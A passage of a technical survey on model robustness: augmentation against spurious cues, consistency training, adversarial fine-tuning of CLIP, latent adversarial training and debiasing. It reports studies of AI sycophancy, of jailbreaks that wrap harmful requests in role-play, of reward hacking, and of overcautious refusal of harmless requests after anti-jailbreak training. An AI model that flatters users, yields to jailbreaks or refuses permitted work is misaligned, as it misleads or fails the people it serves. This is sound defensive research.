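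Sometimes a supposed false cue is part of the true feature. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in language models that prioritise emergency patients, compares medical records with copies in which the patient's gender and name are changed. It excludes cases such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, because changing the gender would make those records medically implausible.

### Generic alterations

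Cropping, flipping and recolouring pictures takes almost no extra work and doesn't require anyone to identify a cue. But these changes break only the cues they alter. Flipping a picture of a waterbird, for example, keeps the water in the background. Another generic method, mixup, blends two training pictures and their labels in proportions such as 70% of one and 30% of the other.

An early large test of whether such methods still help pretrained models came from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training*. They trained 1,330 models from seven pretrained starting points. They also tried GroupMix, a version of mixup that gives more weight to labels from small groups. These are some of their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

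| Network | Pretraining pictures | Crops and flips | Mixup | GroupMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 1.3 million | 76.3% | 79.5% | 84.1% |
| Vision transformer | 14.2 million | 88.5% | 88.2% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 80.7% | 82.6% | 85.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 14.2 million | 82.9% | 86.5% | 87.5% |

With the transformer, more pretraining alone adds 12.2 points, GroupMix alone adds 7.8, and both together add 15.2, which is 4.8 less than the sum of the separate gains. Much of that shortfall comes from having fewer errors left to correct. GroupMix removes 33% of the errors after the smaller pretraining run and 26% after the larger one. With ResNet-50, the combined gain is 0.3 points more than the sum, well within the noise. So better pretraining doesn't make augmentation redundant on this dataset. However, every run also sampled the groups equally often, and GroupMix uses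 group labels, so the results in the table partly reflect rebalancing.

Results on other datasets were less favourable. On tissue slides from a new hospital, GroupMix scored 10.7 points higher than standard alterations with the benchmark's default network, but 0.4 points lower on average across the seven pretrained models. The two tests used different optimisers and networks, so pretraining may not explain the whole change. On DomainNet, where the test pictures are in a style absent from training, mixup lowered average accuracy from 45.8% to 44.7%. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained over 85,000 models for *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* and found that pretraining and augmentation often gave large gains, but no method was best on every dataset and shift.

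Generic changes to training text seem to add little after pretraining. *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (Longpre, Wang and DuBois, 2020) tested random word edits and back-translation (translating a sentence into another language and back). Both methods had helped older models, but neither consistently improved BERT, XLNet or RoBERTa, even when training data were scarce. A likely reason is that pretraining had already taught these models that such variants mean the same thing.

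### Counterfactual edits to text

Counterfactual data augmentation changes one feature of a text and leaves the rest alone. The simplest kind changes an irrelevant attribute and keeps the label, as in the word-swapping that Xie and Lukasiewicz tested. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports that adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence reduced a classifier's accuracy gap between male and female examples to 0.7 points. Overall accuracy fell from 96.7% to 95.6%, which the paper attributes to the many near-duplicate sentences.

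Swapping words from a fixed list can also produce strange text. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses a language model to choose the replacement that fits. The candidates for replacing "young" in "the young researcher" include "senior", "wrinkly" and "over-60s", but only "senior" sounds natural. This method makes better sentences but requires a model call for each swap.

An editor can instead change the true feature just enough to change the correct label, leaving everything else the same. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) did this with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither.

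| Training data | Ordinary test pairs | Edited test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary and edited pairs | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 64.3% |

On edited pairs, training on the mixed dataset worked better than training on 60 times as much ordinary data. But those test pairs came from the same kind of editing as the training pairs. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested on other datasets and found no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data. Training on edited pairs sometimes made models less robust. Since people take about as long to edit a pair as to write one, the paper reported no obvious value in paying for edits as training data.

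*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why the edits can fail. Suppose a picture caption mentions two children eating pizza, and the editor changes "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking" to create a contradiction. A model trained on such pairs can learn to check only the verb. It then misses the contradiction in "the three children are eating". The number of children is a true feature, but it looks as uninformative as a false cue because no edit changed it.

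They proved for a simple linear model that edits do more harm than good when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the true features' combined strength, measured as a sum of squares. The effect also appeared in tests with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. A model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions. On edits involving negation, it scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on ordinary pairs. Training on more kinds of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset. Human editors introduced cues of their own, and their edits strengthened SNLI's existing link between negation and contradiction.

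Machine-written edits can be more varied than human edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) let a language model make larger changes to film reviews than human editors had. Classifiers trained on the model's edits beat those trained on the human edits in most tests on other data.

### Generated examples

Image generators can place an object in surroundings that the dataset lacks. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, first learn a token that describes the true object. They then use a generator to combine the object with elements from other classes, and retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset. Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, start with the classifier's mistakes. They find the parts of each image that it wrongly attends to and generate new images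 from those parts, so they don't need group labels.

A small, well-chosen set can be enough, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found with 64 edited face images. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) notes that accuracy doesn't necessarily rise with the number of generated pictures, because generators still leave artefacts. Minor errors may matter less. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) used 20,892 generated pairs to improve a model's matching of pictures and captions, and removing the pairs that human checkers had labelled wrongly made little difference.

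Retrieving real pictures is an inexpensive alternative to generating new ones. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that real pictures retrieved from a generator's own training data worked better than pictures from the generator. The paper suggests that generation could still be valuable for combinations of objects that the training data lack. Breaking a false cue often requires such combinations.

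For text, *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2024) compared paraphrases from language models with older methods on six datasets. The paraphrases were worth their cost only when the developer started with very few examples, and older methods often gave equal or better accuracy. Generators have changed a lot since 2024, so both comparisons may underrate current generators.

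### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data can fail to remove a false cue learned in pretraining. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures and pretrained a small network, ResNet-18, on the result. They then fine-tuned it on datasets without yellow squares. Adding the square to a test picture still caused extra errors, especially when they had retrained only the last layer.

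The linear model from the discussion of pretraining predicts this result, since fine-tuning can't change the weight on a feature that is absent from the fine-tuning data. Removing a cue from the data therefore has a different effect from randomising it. When Salman and colleagues added yellow squares equally often to images of every class in the fine-tuning data, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer left some of it.

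More natural cues also persisted. A network that had learned to associate dogs with people remained sensitive to people after full fine-tuning on pictures without people. Another network still associated men with old age after last-layer retraining on equal numbers of young and old men and women.

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained every layer of a ResNet-50 and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They compared a model pretrained to recognise gender with models pretrained on other facial attributes. After fine-tuning on 1,024 pictures, the gender model was more biased on only 4 of 11 new tasks. The difference disappeared after about 512 pictures for detecting earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. In one case, changing a gender correlation in the fine-tuning data from 20% to 30% nearly halved the bias without reducing performance.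 They think Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because of frozen layers, but that can't explain the cases in which bias survived full fine-tuning.

Evidence on language models is also mixed. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) attributes most of the variation in a fine-tuned model's bias to the fine-tuning data. But *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reweighted two datasets to weaken misleading word cues, and RoBERTa still relied on such cues after fine-tuning. Networks trained from scratch did too, so pretraining can't be the only cause.

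Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so we would expect more bias to survive. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models linked each of 40 occupations to "he" than to "she". The correlation between these biases before and after prompting was at least 0.94, which shows that the pattern across occupations persisted, though the biases may have shrunk. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a simple prompt.

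### Consistency training for language models

Augmentation with labels already pushes a model towards consistent answers. If the loss ℓ is a distance, Liu and colleagues point out, then for two altered copies x₁ and x₂ of the same example

ℓ(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ ℓ(f(x₁), y) + ℓ(f(x₂), y)

If two answers are both within 0.1 of the correct one, they are within 0.2 of each other. Consistency training directly reduces the distance between the two answers, so it doesn't need a correct label. But the answers can agree and both be wrong.

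*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to two failures of language models. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user who is wrong. A jailbreak is added text, such as a role-play scenario, that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In both cases the model behaves well on the plain prompt and badly on a "wrapped" version with extra text.

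*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced the output-level method. The model first answers a plain prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer when a misleading cue is added to the prompt. The paper found that training against one kind of cue also reduced the effect of eight others.

The activation-level method works on the lists of numbers inside the model. It minimises

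the average over layers and words of ‖h(wrapped; θ) − h(plain; θ₀)‖²

where h is the list for one word at one layer, θ is the weights in training, and θ₀ is the original weights. The average covers only the words at the end that both prompts share. Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues copied these numbers from the plain prompt into a small Gemma model as it read the wrapped one. The share of questions on which it avoided flattery rose from 49% to 86%, which suggested that matching them could work.

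They trained separate models against flattery and jailbreaks:

| Model and method | Avoids flattery | General knowledge | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 67.8% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, output-level | 79.5% | 82.3% | 11.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, activation-level | 80.1% | 83.3% | 56.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
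| Gemini 2.5 Flash, output-level | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation-level | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |

The methods are about equally good against flattery, but output-level training stops far more jailbreaks. It also makes Gemini refuse many harmless requests that look harmful. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of such requests to the training data would fix this, but they didn't test it.

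Combining the two methods worked no better than output-level training alone. Averaged over two jailbreak tests, attacks on Gemini succeeded 57.5% of the time originally, 38.1% after activation-level training, 5.7% after output-level training and 6.6% after both. The interaction is −20.3 points, meaning the joint reduction was that much smaller than the sum of the separate reductions. Output-level training left little room for improvement, but if activation-level training had stopped the same share of the remaining attacks as it did alone, the joint rate would have been about 3.8%. The activation loss had a very small weight in training, so the output loss may have overwhelmed it.

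Training a model on its own answers also avoids the damage that outside answers can cause. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini against flattery with answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its general-knowledge score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. This fits the earlier finding that language models forget more when the training answers are very different from their own.

Training a model on its own answers helps only if those answers are good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained models to misbehave and then applied consistency training. In models that already flattered users, activation-level training increased flattery by 18.8 points on average. Output-level training increased it by 10.0 points, though not consistently across runs. The plain answers often contained flattery, so training reinforced it. Both methods greatly reduced reward hacking,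 but neither had a reliable effect on a false cue planted in restaurant reviews.

Consistency training also assumes that the added text is irrelevant, but a user's suggestion can be right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested four methods on small Gemma and Llama models and found that correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. In the causal account, training treated the suggestion like a randomised background, although a knowledgeable user's opinion is real evidence.

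The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared, which in training was always before the question. With activation-level training, Llama followed 82% fewer wrong suggestions when they came before the answer options, but only 17% fewer when equally persuasive ones came after. Like the models trained on a single kind of edit, it became resistant mainly to the alteration seen in training.

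## Adversarial training of pretrained models

Consistency training uses alterations that a developer chose, and it may not protect against others. Adversarial training instead searches at every step for the small alteration that harms the model most. This makes CLIP much harder to fool, but accuracy on unaltered images usually falls, especially on tasks that the fine-tuning data didn't cover. Several methods from 2026 avoid much of that loss, though their inventors disagree about its cause.

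### The inner and outer loops

In adversarial training, an inner loop searches for the worst change to an input, and an outer loop then updates the weights. With a linear classifier, the inner loop needs only one step.

Suppose a model scores a picture as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where a positive score means "cat", and its loss on a cat picture is ln(1 + e^(−score)). The weights are (1, 2) and one cat picture has features (1, 0.1), so its score is 1.2 and the loss is 0.26. An attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2. Both weights are positive, so the worst change lowers both features by 0.2, to (0.8, −0.1). The score falls to 0.6 and the loss rises to 0.44.

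For this loss, a gradient step of size 1 multiplies the features by 1/(1 + e^score) and adds the result to the weights:

| Picture used for the update | Features | Multiplier | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 0.1) | 0.23 | (1.23, 2.02) |
| Altered | (0.8, −0.1) | 0.35 | (1.28, 1.96) |

Ordinary training raises both weights. Adversarial training lowers the weight on x₂, because an attacker can reverse its sign.

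Giving up x₂ can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. Suppose x₂ is 0.1 for every cat and −0.1 for every dog, while x₁ is 1 for 90% of cats and −1 for 90% of dogs, with the signs reversed for the rest. A model that uses only x₂ is right every time on ordinary pictures and never under attack, while one that uses only x₁ is right 90% of the time in both cases. No model can be right every time in both cases, because an attacker can turn an unusual cat, (−1, 0.1), and a typical dog, (−1, −0.1), into the same picture, (−1, 0). Some of the conflict between ordinary accuracy and robustness can therefore come from the task itself, however good the training method is.

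A deep network's loss is nonlinear, so the inner loop takes several small steps. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the model, which makes adversarial training slow. The number of steps also affects the result. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original TeCoA, a widely used method for CLIP, took two steps per image and trained for 10 epochs, but later researchers got better results with 10 steps and two epochs.

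### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA fine-tunes CLIP's image part on ImageNet and freezes the text part. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey, explains that standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability by breaking the match between pictures and captions. TeCoA therefore keeps the captions in its loss:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max −log [exp(cos(f(x + δ; θ), g(t_y))/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(f(x + δ; θ), g(tₖ))/τ)]

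The maximum is over all allowed changes δ. As in FLYP's loss, f and g turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and t_y is the correct caption. The cosine measures how similar two lists are, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

FARE, which *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced, uses neither captions nor labels. It keeps an altered picture's features close to those that the original model gave the unaltered picture:

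minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max ‖f(x + δ; θ) − f(x; θ₀)‖²

Because the features keep their original meaning, a developer can put the new image encoder into a larger vision-language model built around CLIP.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain: Boosting Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-language Models* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 14 datasets that neither had trained on. The attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard test suite, and could change each colour value by up to 1/255 of its range.

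| Model | Ordinary pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |

TeCoA loses 10.7 points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and FARE loses only 2.6, but TeCoA is much more robust. In October 2026, *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) retested seven older methods under shared conditions. On ordinary pictures, FARE still did better than most of its newer rivals, and TeCoA was usually last.

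Adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy mainly on tasks outside the training data. In tests reported in *AGFT* (Cui, Guan and colleagues, 2026), TeCoA raised ordinary accuracy on ImageNet from 59.5% to 63.5%, but lowered it from 83.6% to 56.2% on dishes of food and from 54.1% to 33.9% on car models.

Training CLIP to withstand larger image changes lowers its ordinary accuracy more. Across Cui and colleagues' 15 datasets, that accuracy was 66.2% before adversarial training, 56.9% after TeCoA with a limit of 1/255, and 38.2% with a limit of 4/255. Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Robustness* that FARE with a limit of 4/255 also reduced ordinary accuracy, from 59.3% to 44.7% on eight unrelated datasets.

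### GRACE and the three-way trade-off

Chopra and colleagues describe a trade-off among ordinary accuracy, accuracy on shifted data and accuracy under attack. Fine-tuning methods that keep the model close to CLIP preserve the first two but give almost no protection against attacks. Adversarial training protects against attacks but does not preserve the other two. Their method, GRACE, aims for all three.

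They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with each method and tested it with AutoAttack at 4/255. "Shifted" is the average over three variants of ImageNet, and "other tasks" is the average over eight unrelated datasets. The last column covers difficult, unaltered photographs.

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted | Other tasks | ImageNet, attacked | Shifted, attacked | Other tasks, attacked | Difficult photographs |
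|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 63.4% | 55.6% | 59.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 56.0% | 57.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2% | 56.1% | 60.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36.2% |
| FLYP | 72.2% | 56.3% | 54.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| TPGM | 74.1% | 56.9% | 58.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| SPD | 73.7% | 56.6% | 58.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.8% |
| TeCoA | 52.5% | 37.2% | 38.8% | 24.4% | 17.3% | 20.8% | 7.5% |
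| FARE | 47.4% | 38.5% | 44.7% | 13.9% | 12.6% | 19.0% | 8.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2% | 41.6% | 45.2% | 26.8% | 18.9% | 22.0% | 10.6% |
| LAAT | 55.5% | 40.5% | 43.5% | 21.5% | 16.1% | 19.6% | 14.4% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 54.4% | 59.6% | 25.4% | 20.6% | 21.1% | 22.7% |

TPGM and SPD limit how far the weights move from their pretrained values. PMG-AFT adds a KL penalty to TeCoA to keep the outputs close to those of the original CLIP. LAAT aligns image features with text embeddings.

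GRACE is about as robust as PMG-AFT, the best of the older adversarial methods, though PMG-AFT does slightly better under attack on ImageNet and on the other tasks. Without an attack, GRACE is more accurate by 16.0 points on ImageNet, 12.8 on shifted pictures and 14.4 on the other tasks. Results were similar with a version of CLIP that divides pictures into smaller patches: GRACE scored 82.3% on ImageNet and 32.4% under attack, compared with 68.5% and 33.6% for PMG-AFT.

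The headline gain of about 13.5 points in average adversarial accuracy is misleading because it combines a larger gain under attack with a loss on unaltered photographs. GRACE averages 22.4% on the three attacked columns, up from zero. The remaining quarter of the average is accuracy on difficult but unaltered photographs, where GRACE scores 12.6 points below the original CLIP.

GRACE trains only LoRA's low-rank updates, and its objective has three terms:

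minimise over θ: ordinary loss + λ₁ max ℓ(f(x + δ; θ + Δ), y) + λ₂ √|det G|

The middle term takes the worst case over small changes Δ to the weights as well as changes δ to the picture. Suppose two settings of the weights fit the data equally well, but a small change to the weights raises the loss by 0.50 at the first and by 0.05 at the second. The term favours the second, where the loss surface is flatter. GRACE allows more complex changes in layers where the surface is steeper.

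The last term compares three lists of features, one for the ordinary picture, one for the altered picture and one from the model with altered weights. G contains their pairwise similarities, and the square root of its determinant is the volume of the slanted box that the three lists span. The volume shrinks to zero as the lists become identical. But it is also zero if two lists are identical and the third is completely different, so this term alone can't guarantee that all three agree.

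Chopra and colleagues tested the added terms separately and together. The adversarial average here is the mixed one described above.

| Added to LoRA fine-tuning | ImageNet | Shifted and other tasks | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.8% | 55.0% | 8.2% |
| Feature alignment | 72.0% | 56.5% | 8.6% |
| Worst-case weights and pictures | 72.5% | 54.0% | 22.2% |
| Both | 74.2% | 57.0% | 22.4% |
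| Interaction | +2.5 | +1.5 | −0.2 |

Nearly all the robustness comes from the worst-case term. The two terms also seem to reinforce each other on ordinary and shifted images, but the interactions are small and the scores come without margins of error.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of flattening from that of ordinary adversarial training, because the worst-case term alters the weights and the pictures at the same time. GRACE also keeps the ordinary loss on unaltered pictures, which TeCoA's objective leaves out, and this difference could explain some of GRACE's advantage.

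Training fewer weights explains another part of GRACE's lead. When Chopra and colleagues restricted TeCoA to LoRA updates, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.0% and its adversarial average from 17.5% to 22.5%. PMG-AFT with trained prompts reached 70.0% on ImageNet and an adversarial average of 22.7%. GRACE's lead over PMG-AFT on ordinary ImageNet images shrinks from 16.0 points to 4.2 when both methods leave most of CLIP frozen.

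### Drift, sharpness and unstable features

GRACE rests on a theorem that bounds a model's worst error across ordinary, shifted and attacked data. The bound grows with the distance from the pretrained weights, the steepness of the loss surface and how much the model's features differ across the three kinds of data. An upper bound can't establish Chopra and colleagues' conclusion that a method must control all three quantities, since a model can have low error even when its bound is high.

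Their measurements support the explanation only in part. TeCoA changed the weights by 47% of their original size and FARE by 43%, compared with 9% for GRACE, and methods that changed the weights more tended to have lower accuracy on the eight other tasks (a correlation of −0.82). But ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights by 38% and lost only 2.1 points on those tasks, while PMG-AFT changed them by 13% and lost 14.1. Accuracy on those tasks evidently depends on what the model was trained on as well as how much its weights changed.

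The evidence on features is more consistent. For each class, the researchers compared the average features of ordinary and attacked pictures, where a similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.48 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.57 after WiSE-FT, 0.72 after TeCoA and 0.85 after GRACE. TeCoA had learned to keep features stable under attack but not under other changes, and it had the lowest similarity on shifted pictures, at 0.78, against 0.89 for GRACE.

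### Where robustness sits in the network

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of an adversarially trained model make it robust. They started with the original CLIP and replaced its components one after another, beginning at the input, with those from a model trained with FARE or TeCoA, measuring accuracy after each replacement.

Swapping in FARE's embedding layer, which turns patches of a picture into lists of numbers, raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0% on pictures of common objects. Adding the attention part of FARE's first block raised it to 80.7%, and later layers added little. On flowers, which FARE had not trained on, replacing the deeper layers with FARE's lowered both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Nie and colleagues conclude that adversarial fine-tuning overfits the deeper layers to ImageNet.

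The early layers also show a real trade-off. On ImageNet, replacing them raised robustness but lowered ordinary accuracy. FARE's embedding layer had become a filter that weakens fine detail. Its first attention block had almost stopped responding to the picture, with a similarity of 0.95 between its outputs for a blank white image and for random photographs, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP. Fine detail is useful but easy to corrupt, like x₂ in the linear example.

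The researchers always replaced components starting from the input, so they didn't test robust deeper layers without robust early ones. Deeper layers may also do worse in a hybrid because they were trained with different early layers. But the full FARE model, which has no such mismatch, also lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets.

Their own method, R-Adapt, freezes CLIP, blurs the input slightly and replaces most of the first attention block's output with a fixed list of numbers. Training that list on 2,000 pictures gave an average of 67.0% on 16 datasets and 57.2% under attack, compared with 56.2% and 52.8% for FARE. They tested the blur and the fixed list separately:

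| Accuracy under attack | Neither | Fixed list | Blur | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 0% | 44.2% | 57.5% | 82.5% | −19.2 |
| Food | 0% | 16.3% | 30.3% | 71.3% | +24.7 |
| Scenes | 0% | 17.6% | 27.9% | 58.2% | +12.7 |
| Satellite images | 0% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 36.7% | +18.1 |

The figure for common objects is negative because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If each fix had removed the same share of errors with or without the other, the joint score would have been 76.3%. The actual score was higher, so the two fixes reinforce each other there too. But together they lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures of food from 90.8% to 80.6%.

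Nie and colleagues' attacks were probably much weaker than those in the other studies. TeCoA lost only 1.4 points under attack in their tests, but 18.0 points on Chopra and colleagues' other tasks with the same limit of 4/255. The pattern across layers may well hold, but a stronger attack could lower R-Adapt's scores substantially.

### Using the pretraining recipe or the original model's answers

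Xing and colleagues blame the conflict on the mismatch between pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning. CLIP learned from varied web pictures, each with its own caption, while TeCoA gives every picture of a dog the same caption. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses CLIP's pretraining loss in both the inner and outer loops and trains on one million captioned pictures from the web.

They also tried two penalties. One keeps the model's caption-matching probabilities for altered pictures close to its probabilities for unaltered pictures and to those of the original CLIP. The other does the same for the image features.

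| Method | Ordinary pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| With the penalty on probabilities | 53.9% | 37.4% |
| With the penalty on features | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| With both | 55.8% | 37.7% |

The probability penalty improves robustness, and the feature penalty improves accuracy on ordinary pictures. Under attack, their gains add up almost exactly, with an interaction of +0.3. On ordinary pictures, the interaction is −1.3, so adding the probability penalty removes about half of the feature penalty's gain.

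The data seem to matter more than the loss. When Xing and colleagues used the pretraining loss on ImageNet with its standard class captions, they did no better than with earlier adversarial methods. Giving each ImageNet picture its own machine-written caption helped, but less than web data did.

Cui and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the labels. A label marks every wrong answer as equally wrong, although CLIP gives a picture of a husky a higher probability of being a wolf than a teapot. Their method, AGFT, first softens the probabilities that the original CLIP gave the unaltered picture by raising each to the power γ and rescaling them to sum to 1. It then trains the model to give the altered picture these softened probabilities.

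| Training target | Husky | Wolf | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original CLIP's probabilities | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Softened, γ = 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

In this made-up example, softening keeps the order of the answers but reduces the confidence, which an adversarially trained model can't easily match.

In their tests with changes of up to 1/255, TeCoA scored 56.9% on ordinary pictures and 38.5% under a simpler attack than AutoAttack. Using the original probabilities gave 61.0% and 45.1%, and the final version, which added softening, gave 61.4% and 46.6%. Most of the gain therefore comes from replacing the labels. The final version also changed τ, so its further gain may not come from softening alone. With τ left at CLIP's own value, softening to γ = 0.4 raised ordinary accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 1.9.

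TGA-ZSR, a comparison method, trains CLIP to attend to the same parts of an altered picture as the original model does. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, Cui and colleagues measured its accuracy at 39.9%, but Xing and colleagues measured 0.07%. Xing and colleagues also measured 37.9% under a simpler attack, so the method may have resisted only that kind of attack. The two studies used slightly different datasets and each trained their own copy of the model, but the gap is so large that it isn't safe to compare scores from separate papers.

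### How much of the conflict is avoidable

All four explanations attribute much of the lost accuracy to adversarial fine-tuning damaging pretrained knowledge, whether through large changes to the weights, overfitted deeper layers, narrow data or crude labels. Limiting that damage improves ordinary accuracy without giving up robustness, as LoRA did for TeCoA and the original model's probabilities did in AGFT. None of these methods removes the remaining conflict between accuracy and robustness, which comes from useful details that an attacker can easily change.

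Nie and colleagues would change only the start of the network, whereas GRACE applies its worst-case weight changes to the middle and later blocks, where the loss surface is steepest, and makes none in the first four blocks. Both approaches work in their inventors' tests, but nobody has compared them under the same attack.

Another option is to defend the model during use, without changing its weights. *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents RITA, a method that compares many cropped and flipped copies of each picture with several captions per class. RITA raised FARE's accuracy under attack from 23.3% to 41.0%, but reached 49.7% with an ordinary CLIP model. On ordinary pictures, RITA scored 46.8% with FARE and 58.6% with ordinary CLIP. If the test conditions were the same, adding FARE to RITA lowers both accuracies.

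*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) also reports a better balance from a defence applied during use than from adversarial fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues object that such defences rely on the attacker not knowing about them. Adversarial training doesn't, because it puts the protection in the weights, so the comparison may look different against an attacker who knows about the defence.

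### Worst-case changes inside a language model

Text doesn't allow the same small steps, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Latent adversarial training, also called continuous adversarial training, applies the inner loop to the lists of numbers that represent a request inside the language model. Those numbers can change smoothly. To teach a model to refuse harmful requests, a developer can use

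minimise over θ: average of max −log π(refusal | h + δ; θ) over harmful requests + ordinary loss on harmless requests

Here h is the internal representation of a request, δ is the worst allowed change to it, and π is the probability of a refusal. Many misleading wordings may have similar effects inside the model, so the developer doesn't need to anticipate every one.

This training can also make the model refuse harmless requests. Suppose one internal number measures how harmful a request seems, and it is 1.0 for a harmful request and 0.4 for a harmless question about household chemicals. If δ can change this number by up to 0.3, the model learns to refuse everything from 0.7 to 1.3. If δ can change it by up to 0.7, that range starts at 0.3 and includes the harmless question. The loss on harmless requests discourages such refusals, but only for requests similar to those in its training data.

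Irpan and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in consistency training, which doesn't search for the worst case. The method that stopped most jailbreaks of Gemini also made it refuse many harmless requests. Gemini's general-knowledge score barely changed, so a developer who checks only that score would miss the refusals.

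## Reducing social bias in language models

Latent adversarial training searches for harmful changes to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Some debiasing methods also change activations, so that the model's answers depend less on a person's race, gender or religion. Others change the weights or the prompt. In their workshop review, Gupta and colleagues describe a shift from treating fairness as a separate goal to treating it as one constraint among several. Most debiasing methods still target one bias at a time, so a developer who measures only that bias can miss damage elsewhere.

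### How the main methods work

Projection methods assume that a concept such as gender corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each word inside it. To find the direction, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, gave models pairs of phrases such as "He is" and "She is" and subtracted one phrase's activations from the other's. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of lists varies most. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is a list of activations, the edit is

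h′ = h − α(h · v)v

The product h · v measures how far h extends along v, and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 1, the edit completely removes the component of h along v.

Suppose h is (2, 1) and the gender direction v is (1, 0). Then h · v is 2, and the edit changes h to (0, 1). Suppose the model also represents profession along the direction p = (0.6, 0.8). Before the edit, h · p is 2.0, and afterwards it is 0.8. The edit was meant to remove gender, but it also removed 60% of the profession component because p is not perpendicular to v.

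Chand and colleagues applied this edit either to only the second-to-last layer or to each of the last five layers. They cite earlier work on word vectors in which words with similar gender associations still clustered together after projection. A model may therefore be able to recover a bias even after the edit removes it from the chosen direction.

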